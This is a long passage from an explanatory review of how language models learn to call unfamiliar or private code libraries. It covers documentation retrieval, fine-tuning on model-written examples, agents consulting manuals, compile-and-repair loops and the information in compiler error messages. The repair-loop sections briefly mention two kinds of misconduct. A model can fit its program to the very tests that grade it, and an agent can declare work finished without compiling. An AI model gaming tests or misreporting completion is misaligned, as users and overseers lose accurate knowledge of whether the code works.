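The second rate somewhat overstates the models' success because it leaves out programs that ignored the change. The share of all programs that both followed the change and ran rose from roughly 34% to 58%. For GPT-4o mini, the strongest model, it rose from 57% to 72%. The study did not check whether the programs that ran gave correct answers.

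Modified functions were the hardest. With full documentation, the models followed 87% of these changes, compared with 95% for replacements and 97% for new functions. The researchers suggest that a small change to a familiar function creates the strongest conflict with what a model has learned. A new function has no old version for the model to use instead, and many of the recommended replacements had existed for years. The failures fit this explanation. In 43.4% of the cases where a model did not follow a modification, it called the right function but ignored the change to its parameters.

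The executable rate supports the explanation less well. It was 58% for modified functions and 64% for new ones, but nearly all of that gap comes from CodeLlama-13B, which scored only 14% on modified functions. Without it, both averages are about 63%.

Documentation can even make results slightly worse. When GPT-4o mini had only the short note, 94 of its 128 programs for modified functions followed the change and ran, compared with 87 when it had the full documentation.

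The researchers also asked the models to reason about the documentation first and then check their own code against it, without anyone running the code. This raised the executable rate from 66% to about 74%. They then classified the remaining failures, mostly with GPT-5 mini. Of the 195 programs that did not follow the change, the model ignored it completely in 42.1% and used only the old function in 16.4%. For new functions, the most common failure was inventing a different function.

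Another 781 programs followed the change but did not run. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these failures, and false assumptions about what the function does or returns caused 16%. Nearly half were unrelated to the change, such as plain syntax errors. In one program, GPT-4o mini chose the right SciPy function for an integral and the right parameter, but set it to `genz-malek` instead of `genz-malik`.

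### Training on examples that the model writes itself

Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Such examples are scarce for a private library. To produce them, Zhang and colleagues first gave DeepSeek-V3 the complete documentation for the ndonnx library and asked it to write 200 practice tasks with solutions. Obvious runtime errors occurred in 46% of the solutions, and 74% used fewer than four of the library's functions.

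Their own method, PriCoder, builds up from simple examples and throws out the bad ones. It begins by picking one to five functions at random and asking the model to write a task and a solution based on their documentation. The random choice favours neglected functions. If accepted examples already use function i in c_i cases, its weight in the draw is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{(c_i + 1)^{0.7}}$$

A function that no example has used gets a weight of 1, while one used in nine examples gets about 0.2. PriCoder then asks the model to combine two or three accepted examples into a new task. The final training set contains two of these combined examples for every simple one.

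Each new example must pass three checks before PriCoder keeps it or builds on it. The code must be valid Python. It must run and pass at least three tests, which the model also writes. A language model then judges whether the task is realistic and whether the solution does what the task asks. People inspected 100 of the accepted examples and found 99 to be valid. The checks also discard some good examples, since 14 of 100 that the judge had rejected were fine.

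Most rejected examples fail when the code is run. For ndonnx, only 15% to 44% of the syntactically valid solutions passed this check, depending on the model. About one in eight of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's examples passed all three checks, so the model had to generate around 160,000 to obtain 20,000 good ones. The accepted examples can teach rules that the signatures leave out, because a solution that broke such a rule would usually have crashed.

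Zhang and colleagues trained each model on its own examples, 20,000 for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda. The table gives pass@1 in percent, with the simplest retrieval method in the second column of results:

| Model and tasks | No help | Retrieval | Perfect specifications | PriCoder | PriCoder and perfect specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, NdonnxEval | 20.36 | 14.97 | 38.05 | 48.17 | 55.44 |
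| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, NdonnxEval | 23.37 | 28.40 | 52.60 | 47.99 | 56.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NdonnxEval | 15.86 | 15.74 | 30.36 | 32.31 | 36.75 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, NumbaEval | 10.59 | 8.07 | 17.97 | 24.12 | 28.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, NumbaEval | 16.04 | 16.68 | 24.97 | 35.61 | 38.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NumbaEval | 8.13 | 6.79 | 13.10 | 23.58 | 27.75 |

In five of the six rows, trained models with no documentation in their prompts did better than models given only perfect specifications. Models with both did best in all six.

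The gains seem to come from learning the particular library rather than from getting used to the style of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained two of the models on examples for one library and tested them on the other. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 23.55% on NdonnxEval after numba-cuda training, almost exactly its untrained score, and the other combinations scored lower than the untrained models.

The kind of training text matters. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on numba-cuda's source code instead, its NumbaEval score fell from 16.04% to 2.41%. Source code shows how a function works inside, which is different from how to call it.

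Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported similarly disappointing results in *KOCO-BENCH*. They tested models on functions from 25 real projects that depend on recent software frameworks, and gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B the frameworks' documentation, source code and usage examples to learn from. Its average pass@1 was 7.5% before fine-tuning, 6.5% after, and 7.4% with retrieval. These differences amount to a few functions, so neither method had a measurable benefit.

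Examples can help in the prompt too. When Zhang and colleagues retrieved four similar PriCoder examples for each task, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 30.96% on NumbaEval, higher than with perfect specifications. On NdonnxEval, the examples helped less than the specifications.

### Cost, upkeep and secrecy

Making 20,000 ndonnx examples and training on them took about a day on a server with eight Nvidia A100 graphics cards, or between 125 and 219 GPU-hours, depending on the model. Most of that time went on writing and checking the examples, while training took about 40 minutes. With only 1,000 examples, the pass@5 of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B still rose from 33% to 51%. Retrieval needs little preparation but makes every prompt longer, so training becomes more worthwhile the more often a company's programmers use the library.

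Training also slightly reduced the models' general coding skill, though it did much less harm than always-on retrieval. Across HumanEval and a second set of ordinary Python problems, the change in pass@1 ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 6.4 points.

Documentation is easier to keep up to date than a fine-tuned model. When a function changes, someone edits its page and the software indexes it again. A fine-tuned model needs new examples and another round of training, and the version it learned first could interfere with the new one, as in the study of Python updates. Training one model on several libraries can also make it less accurate. When Jiang and colleagues trained a model on two frameworks from different fields in turn, its pass@1 dropped from 7.1% to 3.6%, although two frameworks from the same field caused no drop. Changing to a newer base model is less of a problem, because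 the examples are reusable. Training on examples written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B raised the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's score on NdonnxEval from 24.62% to 53.20%.

Retrieval and fine-tuning can both keep a library secret if the company runs the model on its own machines, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues worked with small models. If the company uses an outside provider, retrieval sends the provider a few pages with each request, while fine-tuning requires giving it the whole training set. A fine-tuned model may also reveal details of the library to anyone who can query it, whereas a search index can withhold pages from people without permission to read them.

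### Agents that look things up themselves

In all these experiments, the model received its information once and could not ask for more. An agent, which is a model in software that lets it choose actions such as opening files and running programs, can consult a manual whenever it needs to. The agent in *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026) controls software that simulates materials made of many particles. It can search the manual by keyword or browse it level by level, and it returns to the documentation after an error from the simulator. One lookup took 3,381 tokens, or 1.4% of the manual.

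Jiang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 6.1% of their tasks by itself and 34.2% inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where it could read the frameworks' documentation and source code and run its programs. For one group of frameworks, where every model had scored zero without this access, the agent solved 62.5% of the tasks, though there were only a few. The agent used about 620,000 tokens per task, compared with 1,760 for the model alone.

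Access to the files did not help a weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It solved 5.2% of the tasks without tools, but 4.5% and 3.6% in two open-source agents, where it often repeated the same searches or lost track of the task.

The best recent evidence comes from libraries that cannot have been in any training data, because AI agents had just written them. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each wrote 15 libraries for jobs such as handling tables or parsing web pages. Three cheaper models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then used the libraries to solve 242 problems. These models had the documentation and source code on disk, were told to read them first, and had no internet access.

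On average, the programs passed between 84% and 87% of their tests, whichever model had written the library. They passed 85% with established libraries such as pandas, so using an unfamiliar library didn't lower the pass rate. But they passed 86% with no library, because every problem could be solved without one. The tests alone therefore don't show that the agents learned anything.

The length and complexity of the programs are more informative. On a scale where 100 means as simple as an expert's solution, programs written without a library scored 46.3. Programs that used Opus 5.5's libraries scored 64.5, slightly more than the 61.5 for established libraries. The agents could hardly have made their programs that much simpler without calling the new functions successfully.

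For the small models of 2024, a new interface was a serious obstacle even with perfect documentation, while a current agent that reads the files and tries out its code can often use a new library well. The comparison is imperfect because in 11 of the 15 cases the new libraries followed the design of a well-known one, so patterns the agents had already learned often worked. The agents could also run their programs on sample inputs, and the study does not separate the benefit of reading from the benefit of seeing errors.

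Unstated or overlooked rules also still cause failures. Orlanski and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna examine 810 programs that failed some of their tests and were longer than the expert's version. The most common main cause, in 23% of them, was that the agent found the right function but missed a fact it needed to use it, such as a required setting. No human checked these judgements, so the percentage is approximate.

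How thoroughly an agent reads also matters. Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna established libraries to work with. At low reasoning effort, it read an average of two library files per problem and passed 51% of the tests. At high effort, it read about 15 files and passed 85%, though it also had more time to think and fix mistakes. In one low-effort attempt, it searched the code of tantivy, a text-search library, for a feature that matches different forms of a word. It looked at only the first 100 lines of results, concluded that the feature did not exist, and scored zero. All six attempts at higher effort used the built-in feature and scored between 79 and 96.

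Agents also tend to search for the names they predict a library will use. Between 64% and 87% of the search terms looked like names from code, and only 16% to 20% shared a word with the task. This works well for a library the model partly learned in training, but agents can easily miss a function with an unexpected name.

In everyday work, agents seem to consult API documentation much less than these experiments require. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, analysed 557 real coding sessions and found that API references made up 1.3% of the agents' interactions with documentation. Most of the rest involved instruction files written for agents and the agents' own notes. Only 7.5% of the interactions followed a failure. The data covered files in the project folder but not websites or comments inside source code, so the agents may have looked up functions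 there.

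## How does a compile-and-repair loop work, step by step?

A model that has written a bad call can correct it only if something reveals the mistake. A compile-and-repair loop does this automatically:

```
program = model(task)
repairs = 0
loop:
    ok, report = compile(program)
    if ok:
        ok, report = run_tests(program)
    if ok:
        return program
    if repairs == limit:
        return failure
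    program = model(task, program, report)
    repairs = repairs + 1
```

The model carries out the first and second-to-last lines, and the harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the rest. The report contains the compiler's diagnostics or, once the program compiles, details of the failed tests. The harness puts the report into the next prompt. Information about a library gained this way is available to the model only while it stays in the prompt, so a new request starts without it unless someone saves it.

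### An invented example

Suppose a company has a private Rust library called `tinqueue`, which stores a queue of jobs on disk. Both the library and the model's answers below are invented, and the diagnostics are shortened versions of what the Rust compiler would print. A user asks for a program that adds one job to a queue. The model has never seen `tinqueue`, so it follows the most common Rust habit and creates the queue with `new`:

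```rust
use tinqueue::Queue;

fn main() {
    let mut queue = Queue::new("jobs");
    queue.push("send invoice 17");
}
```

```
error[E0599]: no function or associated item named `new` found for struct `Queue`
4 |     let mut queue = Queue::new("jobs");
  |                            ^^^ function or associated item not found in `Queue`
note: if you're trying to build a new `Queue`, consider using `Queue::open`
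```

The model has learned that `new` does not exist and that `open` probably does the same job. It changes the name and keeps the rest of the line:

```
error[E0061]: this function takes 2 arguments but 1 argument was supplied
4 |     let mut queue = Queue::open("jobs");
  |                     ^^^^^^^^^^^-------- argument #2 of type `&Path` is missing
```

Now the model knows that `open` needs a second argument, a path. The type does not say which path, but the directory for the queue's files is a sensible guess. Rust's own file functions accept a path written as plain text, so the model passes the text `"data"`:

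```
error[E0308]: mismatched types
4 |     let mut queue = Queue::open("jobs", "data");
  |                                         ^^^^^^ expected `&Path`, found `&str`
```

This library, unlike the standard functions, insists on a path object. A more careful model might have seen that from the previous message and saved a round. The next version compiles:

```rust
use std::path::Path;
use tinqueue::Queue;

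fn main() {
    let mut queue = Queue::open("jobs", Path::new("data"));
    queue.push("send invoice 17");
}
```

The last two errors are typical of unfamiliar interfaces. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues had the Rust compiler check programs for the UpdatedAPI tasks while models were still writing them. Mismatched types made up 37.4% of the reported errors, and wrong numbers of arguments made up 18.1%.

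The finished program still loses the invoice. In `tinqueue`, `push` only places a job in memory, and nothing reaches the disk until the program calls `queue.commit()`. This program ends without calling it. The compiler reports no error because all the names, argument counts and types are right. A test that added a job and took it out again within the same program would pass. A test that reopened the queue would fail because the job was missing, but the test report would not mention `commit`. The model would have to guess the function, perhaps from its knowledge of databases, or look through the library.

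### Origins

Automatic repair from compiler messages is older than today's large models. Yasunaga and Liang (2020), in *Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback*, trained a neural network, DrRepair, solely for this purpose. It read a C or C++ program with the compiler's first error message, picked a line and rewrote it. To get enough training examples, they damaged working programs in typical ways, such as deleting a bracket or changing a variable's type.

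DrRepair processed 6,971 student programs that did not compile, repeating the procedure on each until it compiled or five attempts had failed. A basic version of the network repaired 34.0% of the programs without the compiler's messages and 62.5% with them, and the full system repaired 68.2%. A repair counted as a success if the program compiled, whether or not it then worked correctly.

Large language models made the special training unnecessary. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave Codex, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarCoder a few worked examples of debugging in the prompt. In each full turn, the model wrote a program, explained it in words, and then received feedback from tests or, if there were none, judged the program itself. The loop ended when the program was judged correct or the model reached the turn limit. Accuracy rose by up to 12% on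 tasks with tests, but by only 2–3% on database queries, where the model had to judge its own programs.

### Editing or regenerating

For a six-line program, the model can rewrite the whole program in each round. *COBOLAssist* (Dau, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for COBOL, an old business language. Its prompt contains the program and the compiler's error log, and the model returns a revised program. In a large project, full rewrites are slow and expensive, and the model may alter code that was already working.

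*Fixing Rust Compilation Errors using LLMs* (Deligiannis, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2023) describes RustAssistant, a Microsoft Research tool that repairs existing projects with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The tool shows the model only the code within 50 lines of each place that the diagnostic mentions. The researchers first asked the model to return the corrected snippets, and accuracy on real projects fell below 10%. They then had the model list each change as the original lines with their line numbers, followed by the replacement. The tool rejects a change if the "original" lines don't match the file. With this format, GPT-4 fixed 73.63% of 182 broken versions of popular Rust projects.

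Later work compares formats for such edits. A search/replace edit quotes the old text and gives its replacement, so it fails if the old text occurs more than once in the file. A unified diff, the format most version-control tools use, includes line numbers to avoid this ambiguity. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) wrote 97 correct edits in both formats. Eleven of the search/replace edits failed because of repeated text. All the unified diffs worked, but they needed about 43% more tokens.

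The format that does best in that comparison may not be the best one for a model, because the comparison leaves out the mistakes a model makes when writing the edit. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026), models were much less accurate with a format like the unified diff, apparently because of the unchanged lines around each edit.

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues let the model choose whether to return whole files, patches or a mixture. If a patch cannot be applied to the file, they describe the problem in the next prompt and repeat the instructions.

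### How much history to keep

The simplest loops keep only the task, the latest program and the latest error. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) used such a loop with seven models, including Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5. The prompt stays short, and the program preserves most of what the model has learned from earlier errors. After the first repair of the queue program, for example, the code contains `open`, but the error message about `new` is no longer in the prompt. If the model later rewrote the program from scratch, it could easily go back to `new`.

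Other loops keep more information from earlier attempts. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues add every rejected program and its diagnostics to the conversation. *EvidenT* (2026), which repairs software packages that fail to build, carries forward the latest build output, a record of earlier edits and a store of findings.

Including earlier attempts in the prompt can also make a model less likely to solve a task. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave three small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder up to eight retries on short Python tasks. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of the retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt. When the models started again from the task alone, 2% to 14% were. The two smallest models also solved more tasks by starting again, but the largest, with 7 billion parameters, solved about as many either way.

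Those tasks needed only ordinary Python, so the model could rely on its training when it started over. With `tinqueue`, starting again from the task alone would discard the only information the model has about `open`. For unfamiliar interfaces, it might be sensible to delete the failed programs but keep a list of what the model learned from the compiler's output.

### When to stop

Every round takes time and money, and a repair can introduce a new fault whose repair brings back the old one. Designers therefore limit the number of rounds, often to three or five, but rarely justify the limit. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) allowed up to ten repairs in several existing tools, using Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Most of the gain came from the first three or four repairs. In a simple loop for writing Java tests, the first repair almost quadrupled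 the number of completed tasks, the second nearly doubled it, and the third added 11.5%. Arimbur likewise found that the first two of four repairs produced 76–95% of the total gain.

These were mostly everyday programming tasks. An unfamiliar interface may need more rounds, because one error can hide the next. The compiler could not check the arguments of `open` until the program called `open` instead of `new`. The queue program needed three repairs just to compile, so with a limit of two it would have counted as a failure, even though the model made progress every time.

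In *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, Li and Krishnamachari (2026) allowed GPT-5 up to 20 rounds per exercise in Idris, a rare language with very strict types. On the difficult exercises, most rounds went to fixing compiler errors, and the model needed few more once the code compiled. In two exercises, the repairs kept causing new errors elsewhere, and the model reached the limit without a solution. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues allowed 15 rounds for their tasks with updated Rust libraries. When they pooled these tasks with a set of C-to-Rust translations, going from 15 to 20 rounds raised the share of programs that compiled from 79.2% to only 80.5%.

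A harness can also check for signs that the model is stuck. RustAssistant works on one error at a time, along with any new errors that the repairs cause. If a round leaves this group of errors unchanged, the tool drops the group and restores the project to its state before the attempt. It ignores line numbers when comparing errors, since an edit higher up in the file can shift an old error to a new line. The queue program would pass this check, because each round ends with a different error.

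A third option is to start afresh after a certain number of rounds. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, calculate that number by assuming that the effectiveness of repair decays exponentially:

$$E(t) = E_0\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here t is the number of repair attempts, E₀ is the share of tasks the model solves before any repair, and λ is the rate of decay, which they estimate separately for each model. Effectiveness has fallen by θ percent after

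$$t_\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{100}{100-\theta}$$

attempts. For one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, λ was 0.755, so effectiveness had fallen by 80% after 1.609 / 0.755, or about 2.1 attempts, which they round up to three. The harness then clears the conversation and gives the model only the original task. Adnan and Kuhn report that well-timed restarts help, but they estimated the rates on HumanEval, which involves no unfamiliar library. For `tinqueue`, a restart after three attempts would come just as the model had found the right call.

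### When to compile and when to test

An Idris program, like a Rust one, has to compile before its tests can run, so Li and Krishnamachari's loop deals with compiler errors first and then returns test failures. Dau and colleagues' loop stops as soon as the COBOL program compiles, without returning test results to the model, so it would have accepted the queue program that loses a job.

Tests can also appear in the first prompt, where they show the model what the program should do. Kiecker and colleagues compared two versions of the tool OpenCodeInterpreter. When the model saw the tests from the start, the first repair increased the number of solved tasks by an average of 4.6%. When it learned about the tests only from its failures, the first repair increased the number almost tenfold. Much of that larger gain probably came from the model learning exactly what the task required, rather than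 from repair in the usual sense.

If the loop returns failures from the same tests that decide the final score, a model can also fit its program to those tests. Arimbur's loop has this weakness. Chen, Lin and colleagues used one set of Python problems with three tests each, showing the model one test and keeping the other two for the final evaluation.

Test failures also seem harder to repair than errors that name a missing function or variable. In Arimbur's experiments, models repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names but only about 45% of failed test assertions. A failed assertion shows that a result is wrong but not which line caused it.

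Compilation can start before the program is complete. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues built a tool that takes a half-written Rust program, closes its open brackets, fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type, and passes the result to the ordinary compiler. If the compiler finds an error that no continuation could fix, the harness interrupts the model and returns the diagnostic. In a test on 961 faulty files, the tool reported the error a median of 3 lines after it occurred. Waiting for the end of the file would have increased the median to 89 lines, all of which the model might have based on the mistake.

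### Fixed loops and agents

In a fixed loop, the harness controls when the code is compiled and what the model sees, whereas an agent controls both itself and uses the compiler as one of its tools. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei et al., 2025) describes agents that also set up their own programming environments and diagnose their own errors.

An agent might not need three failures to learn how to open a queue. Rust's package manager normally keeps the source code of a project's libraries on the same machine. A search there for `pub fn`, the words that usually begin a public function, would find `open`, `push` and `commit` together. An agent without access to the source could cause an informative error on purpose. The line

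`let () = Queue::open;`

is useless in a real program, but the resulting type error shows the types of both arguments and of the result.

The agent could also write a small program to check whether jobs survive, assuming that `tinqueue` has a `len` function for counting them:

```rust
let mut queue = Queue::open("probe", Path::new("data"));
queue.push("test");
drop(queue);
let queue = Queue::open("probe", Path::new("data"));
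println!("{}", queue.len());
```

The third line closes the queue and the fourth opens it again. The program prints 0, so the agent discovers the lost job without a test for it. A fixed loop that only compiles the code and runs the supplied tests could not run this experiment.

This freedom helps only if the agent uses it well. It may never check whether the jobs survive, or it may declare the work finished without compiling. Weaker models may also repeat the same steps, as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did with its searches. A fixed loop compiles every attempt and gives every model the same kind of feedback. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues chose one for their Rust experiments because it isolates the effect of the compiler's messages. Its results may understate what the same models could do if they could also explore the library.

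## What does a compiler's error message tell the model?

In the `tinqueue` example, three error messages were enough for the model to call a library it had never seen. Some parts of those messages contained facts about the library, while others only gave the location of an error.

### The parts of a diagnostic

The third message was this one:

```
error[E0308]: mismatched types
4 |     let mut queue = Queue::open("jobs", "data");
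  |                                         ^^^^^^ expected `&Path`, found `&str`
```

It contains most of the usual parts of a diagnostic. The last row of the table comes from the first message, in which the compiler rejected `Queue::new`.

| Part | In the example | What the model learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | `error` | The program breaks a rule |
| Location | Line 4, `"data"` | Where the compiler noticed the problem |
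| Error class | `E0308`, mismatched types | What kind of problem it is |
| Found type | `&str` | What the program passed to `open` |
| Expected type | `&Path` | What `open` requires |
| Suggested name | `Queue::open` | A function that exists in the library |

The verdict, location, error class and found type only narrow the search. The verdict, for example, rules out `Queue::new` but leaves many other possible names. These four details would be enough for a model that knew `tinqueue` and had made a slip, but a model that has never seen the library also needs the expected type and the suggested name, because it has no other source for them.

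Compilers usually pick a suggestion by comparing spellings or types. Comparing spellings can match `isin` to `is_in`, but is unlikely to match `order_by` to `sort`. If the suggested function does a different job, a model that accepts it may produce a program that compiles but is wrong.

A tool can also rearrange the parts of an error message before the model sees them. The tool in *Mitigating Implicit Inconsistencies in Patch Porting* (2026), which adapts a bug fix to another version of a program, requests the compiler's diagnostics as structured data. It then shows the model the faulty line, the exact part the compiler flagged, and the message with its notes.

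A manual for `tinqueue` would contain the same facts about `open` and many more, but the right page would have to be found first. The best retrieval method that Zhang and colleagues tested found only about a tenth of the functions needed for their numba-cuda tasks. An error message needs no search because it is already tied to the faulty call. It also identifies a specific mistake. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B had the rule for `ndonnx.multiply` in its prompt and still passed two ordinary arrays, but an error at that line would have been harder to overlook. The compiler also checks code against the installed version of a library, so its messages can't describe an older one. GPT-5's results in Idris are consistent with these advantages, since compiler errors helped it more than manuals did.

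The manual is better for anything the program leaves out, such as the missing call to `commit`.

### Experiments that change the message

Few studies keep the faulty program the same and vary only what the model sees. Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026), in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, ran the most direct test. They used Shplait, a teaching language with strict types and almost no public code. From ten working programs of 54 to 113 lines, they made 60 faulty ones, each with a single type error. Models then tried to repair every program ten times with each of four kinds of feedback. In one condition, the researchers switched off the type checker, so the model saw only failed tests. In the others, it saw a type error in varying detail. The table gives the percentage of successful repairs:

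| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests only | 33.5 | 92.8 | 62.8 |
| The two conflicting types | 41.7 | 93.3 | 54.0 |
| Types and the place where the checker noticed the conflict | 47.8 | 94.2 | 65.8 |
| Types and every expression involved | 52.8 | 95.7 | 69.7 |

Each extra piece of information in the error message helped Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model from 2024. Adding a location may help more than the results show, because a bug put locations into some of the messages that should have contained only the types. Most successful repairs worked on the first edit, so a better message seems mainly to improve the model's first attempt.

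Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired nearly everything with any kind of feedback, so the researchers made the task much harder by replacing all the names in the programs with meaningless two-letter ones. In that version, failed tests helped more than the pair of types alone, possibly because a failed test shows concrete values, such as an expected list `[5]` where the program produced `[[], 5]`, which reveal what the program is for.

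Results for individual errors often went against the averages. One search-tree program mistakenly called `cons`, which adds an item to a list, instead of `append`, which joins two lists. Qwen repaired it in all ten attempts when it saw only that a number conflicted with a list of numbers, but in only two when the message listed all nine expressions involved. For a fault in a queue program, Qwen succeeded in all ten attempts with the full list and in none with either of the two shorter messages.

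The checker can also report the wrong line. It pointed to the faulty line in 39 of the 60 programs, but was between 1 and 44 lines off in the other 21. Krishnamurthi and Flatt saw no obvious connection between this distance and the success rate, though they did not test for one.

The model's prompt already contained the whole program, the Shplait manual and a list of built-in functions, so the error messages could narrow the search but added few facts the model lacked. A message about a private library may well be more useful.

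**Poor and informative compilers.** Verilog, a language for designing chips, has compilers of very different quality. Icarus Verilog sometimes stops with the message "I give up.", while the commercial compiler Quartus often recommends a specific correction, according to *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025). The experiments in *RTLFixer* (2023) gave GPT-3.5 one attempt to repair each faulty program:

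| Feedback | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| A bare request to correct the error | 41.4% |
| Icarus message | 53.6% |
| Quartus message | 58.7% |
| Icarus message and an explanation of that kind of error | 80.0% |
| Quartus message and an explanation of that kind of error | 89.9% |

The software looked up each explanation by the error's tag. These explanations helped far more than switching to the better compiler, but the result may not apply to libraries. A general explanation of mismatched types would not show that `open` needs a path. For a library, the closest equivalent is to look up the function that caused the error. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026) describes an older tool, CoCoGen, which similarly uses the compiler's message to search the rest of the project.

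GPT-4 gained much less from better feedback on the Verilog programs, rising from 91% to 98%. The programs were also fairly easy to repair. *HDLdebugger* (2024) reports that in a pilot test on industrial code, RTLFixer succeeded only 28.35% of the time and GPT-4 alone only 6.35%.

Kjellberg and colleagues gave 16 models of very different sizes access to the C compiler gcc and up to five attempts at each of 699 tasks. On the tasks where the compiler helped, syntax errors fell by 75% and "undefined reference" errors by 87%. An undefined-reference message includes the name of the function that the compiler's tools could not find, so the model has something specific to correct. But no model retried without the messages, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts. The researchers also point out that an error's class can be misleading. For example, gcc reports a syntax error when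 a model answers in plain English instead of writing a program.

In Python, models have repaired fewer programs with error messages than without them. The benchmark *FeedbackEval* (2025) uses pylint, a tool that looks for suspicious code without running it, as its source of "compiler" feedback. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of that study on 394 tasks. GPT-4o repaired 54.1% of the programs with pylint's messages, 57.5% with a simple request to fix the code, and 60.4% with reports of failed tests. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 55.9%, 62.5% and 66.6%.

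Pylint often reports something other than the bug. In an example from *FeedbackEval*, the tool flagged unused arguments, and the model fixed those but left the bug in place.

Lalonde and colleagues then tested GPT-4o-mini on 50 Java programs that did not compile. It repaired 47 with the compiler's messages and 46 with the sentence "The code is wrong. Please fix it." Almost all the faults were syntax errors, which a model trained on Java can find by reading the code, so the messages could add little information. A message about a function the model has never seen could add more, so this result is weak evidence against compiler messages for unfamiliar interfaces.

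**Adding more text to a compiler error does not always help the model repair code.** *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) added repair hints of five lengths to compiler errors. A language model that had seen the correct fix wrote the hints, leaving out all names and line numbers. The middle length worked best, and the researchers think the two longest versions scattered the model's attention. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026), explanations written by a model gave mixed results. On three tasks in C, C++ and Rust, one repair succeeded without the explanations and none succeeded with them. In another small test, a program trace with an explanation led to two repairs in six attempts, while the other conditions led to none. Both tests are too small to show whether explanations help.

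Models have to learn to read error messages, just as they have to learn a library, and some error formats are rare in public text. *shitty types*, a programmer's 2025 blog post, describes models guessing badly when given errors from the complicated types of a TypeScript library, and having trouble resolving Python errors from type checkers other than the widely used mypy. This is one person's experience with models that are now old. But Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues made a similar assumption when they kept the Rust compiler's usual layout for their diagnostics, because models had probably seen it most often in training.

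Messages written for human programmers may also call for steps a model can't take. An agent can correct a wrong argument, but it usually can't issue itself a new password. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) covers 3,001 messages from 150 servers that connect agents to outside tools, and its title gives the main result. Krishnamurthi and Flatt suggest that compilers could offer a short message for people and a detailed one for AI systems.

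None of these experiments varied the error messages for a library that was new to the model. The claim that expected types and suggested names matter most for unfamiliar interfaces is therefore inferred from what the messages contain, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

### Cascades of errors

Suppose a model writes a program that calls `enqueue` in twelve places to add jobs with `tinqueue`, which has no function by that name. The compiler reports twelve errors, all caused by the same wrong name. Similarly, if the program defines the queue's directory as text, every later line that needs a path may cause a type error.

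Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues found that the error reports models received after finishing a Rust file contained 13.8 diagnostics on average, and sometimes several hundred when the task was to translate a program from C. The model then has to work out which errors caused the others, and the useful message may be far down the list.

Reporting errors in a batch has advantages too, since the model can fix several unrelated mistakes in one round. In the same study, feedback on finished files achieved more per round at first than feedback on one early error at a time, but the early feedback overtook it from the fourth round.

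Agents that choose when to compile may also find errors late or not at all. *Trellis* (2026) reports that, in tests of three recent open models, 24–37% of the attempts that produced a final patch introduced at least one compiler error. Of those attempts, 30–74% still had compiler errors at the end. In some cases, the agent never recompiled the affected file. Yet 40–60% of the successful repairs needed changes only to the passage the agent had just edited, so an immediate error message could have led to a quick fix.

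### Checking a program before it is finished

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues call their method of checking half-written Rust programs generative compilation. To see how their tool prepares such a program for the compiler, suppose the model has written this much:

```rust
fn main() {
    let mut queue = Queue::open("jobs", "data");
    queue.pu
```

The tool turns it into something like this:

```rust
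fn main() {
    let mut queue = Queue::open("jobs", "data");
    &queue;
    hole()
}
```

It copies the finished line unchanged. From the unfinished `queue.pu` it keeps only `queue`, since the rest of the name is still open. Then it adds a placeholder and the missing bracket. The placeholder is an ordinary Rust function that promises to return a value of whatever type the context requires:

```rust
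const fn hole<T>() -> T { panic!() }
```

The placeholder would crash the program if anyone ran it, but the tool only checks the program. The compiler finds the mismatch between `"data"` and a path before the model writes the next line. The tool converts the compiler's message to refer to the model's own text. The harness then restarts the model with a prompt that contains the partial program and the converted message, but not the placeholder.

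A half-written call has too few arguments, so the tool fills in the missing ones. If the model has written `Queue::open("jobs",` so far, the tool gets the number of arguments `open` takes from the compiler and uses `hole()` for the rest. If the model has already written too many arguments, the tool keeps them all, and the compiler correctly rejects the call.

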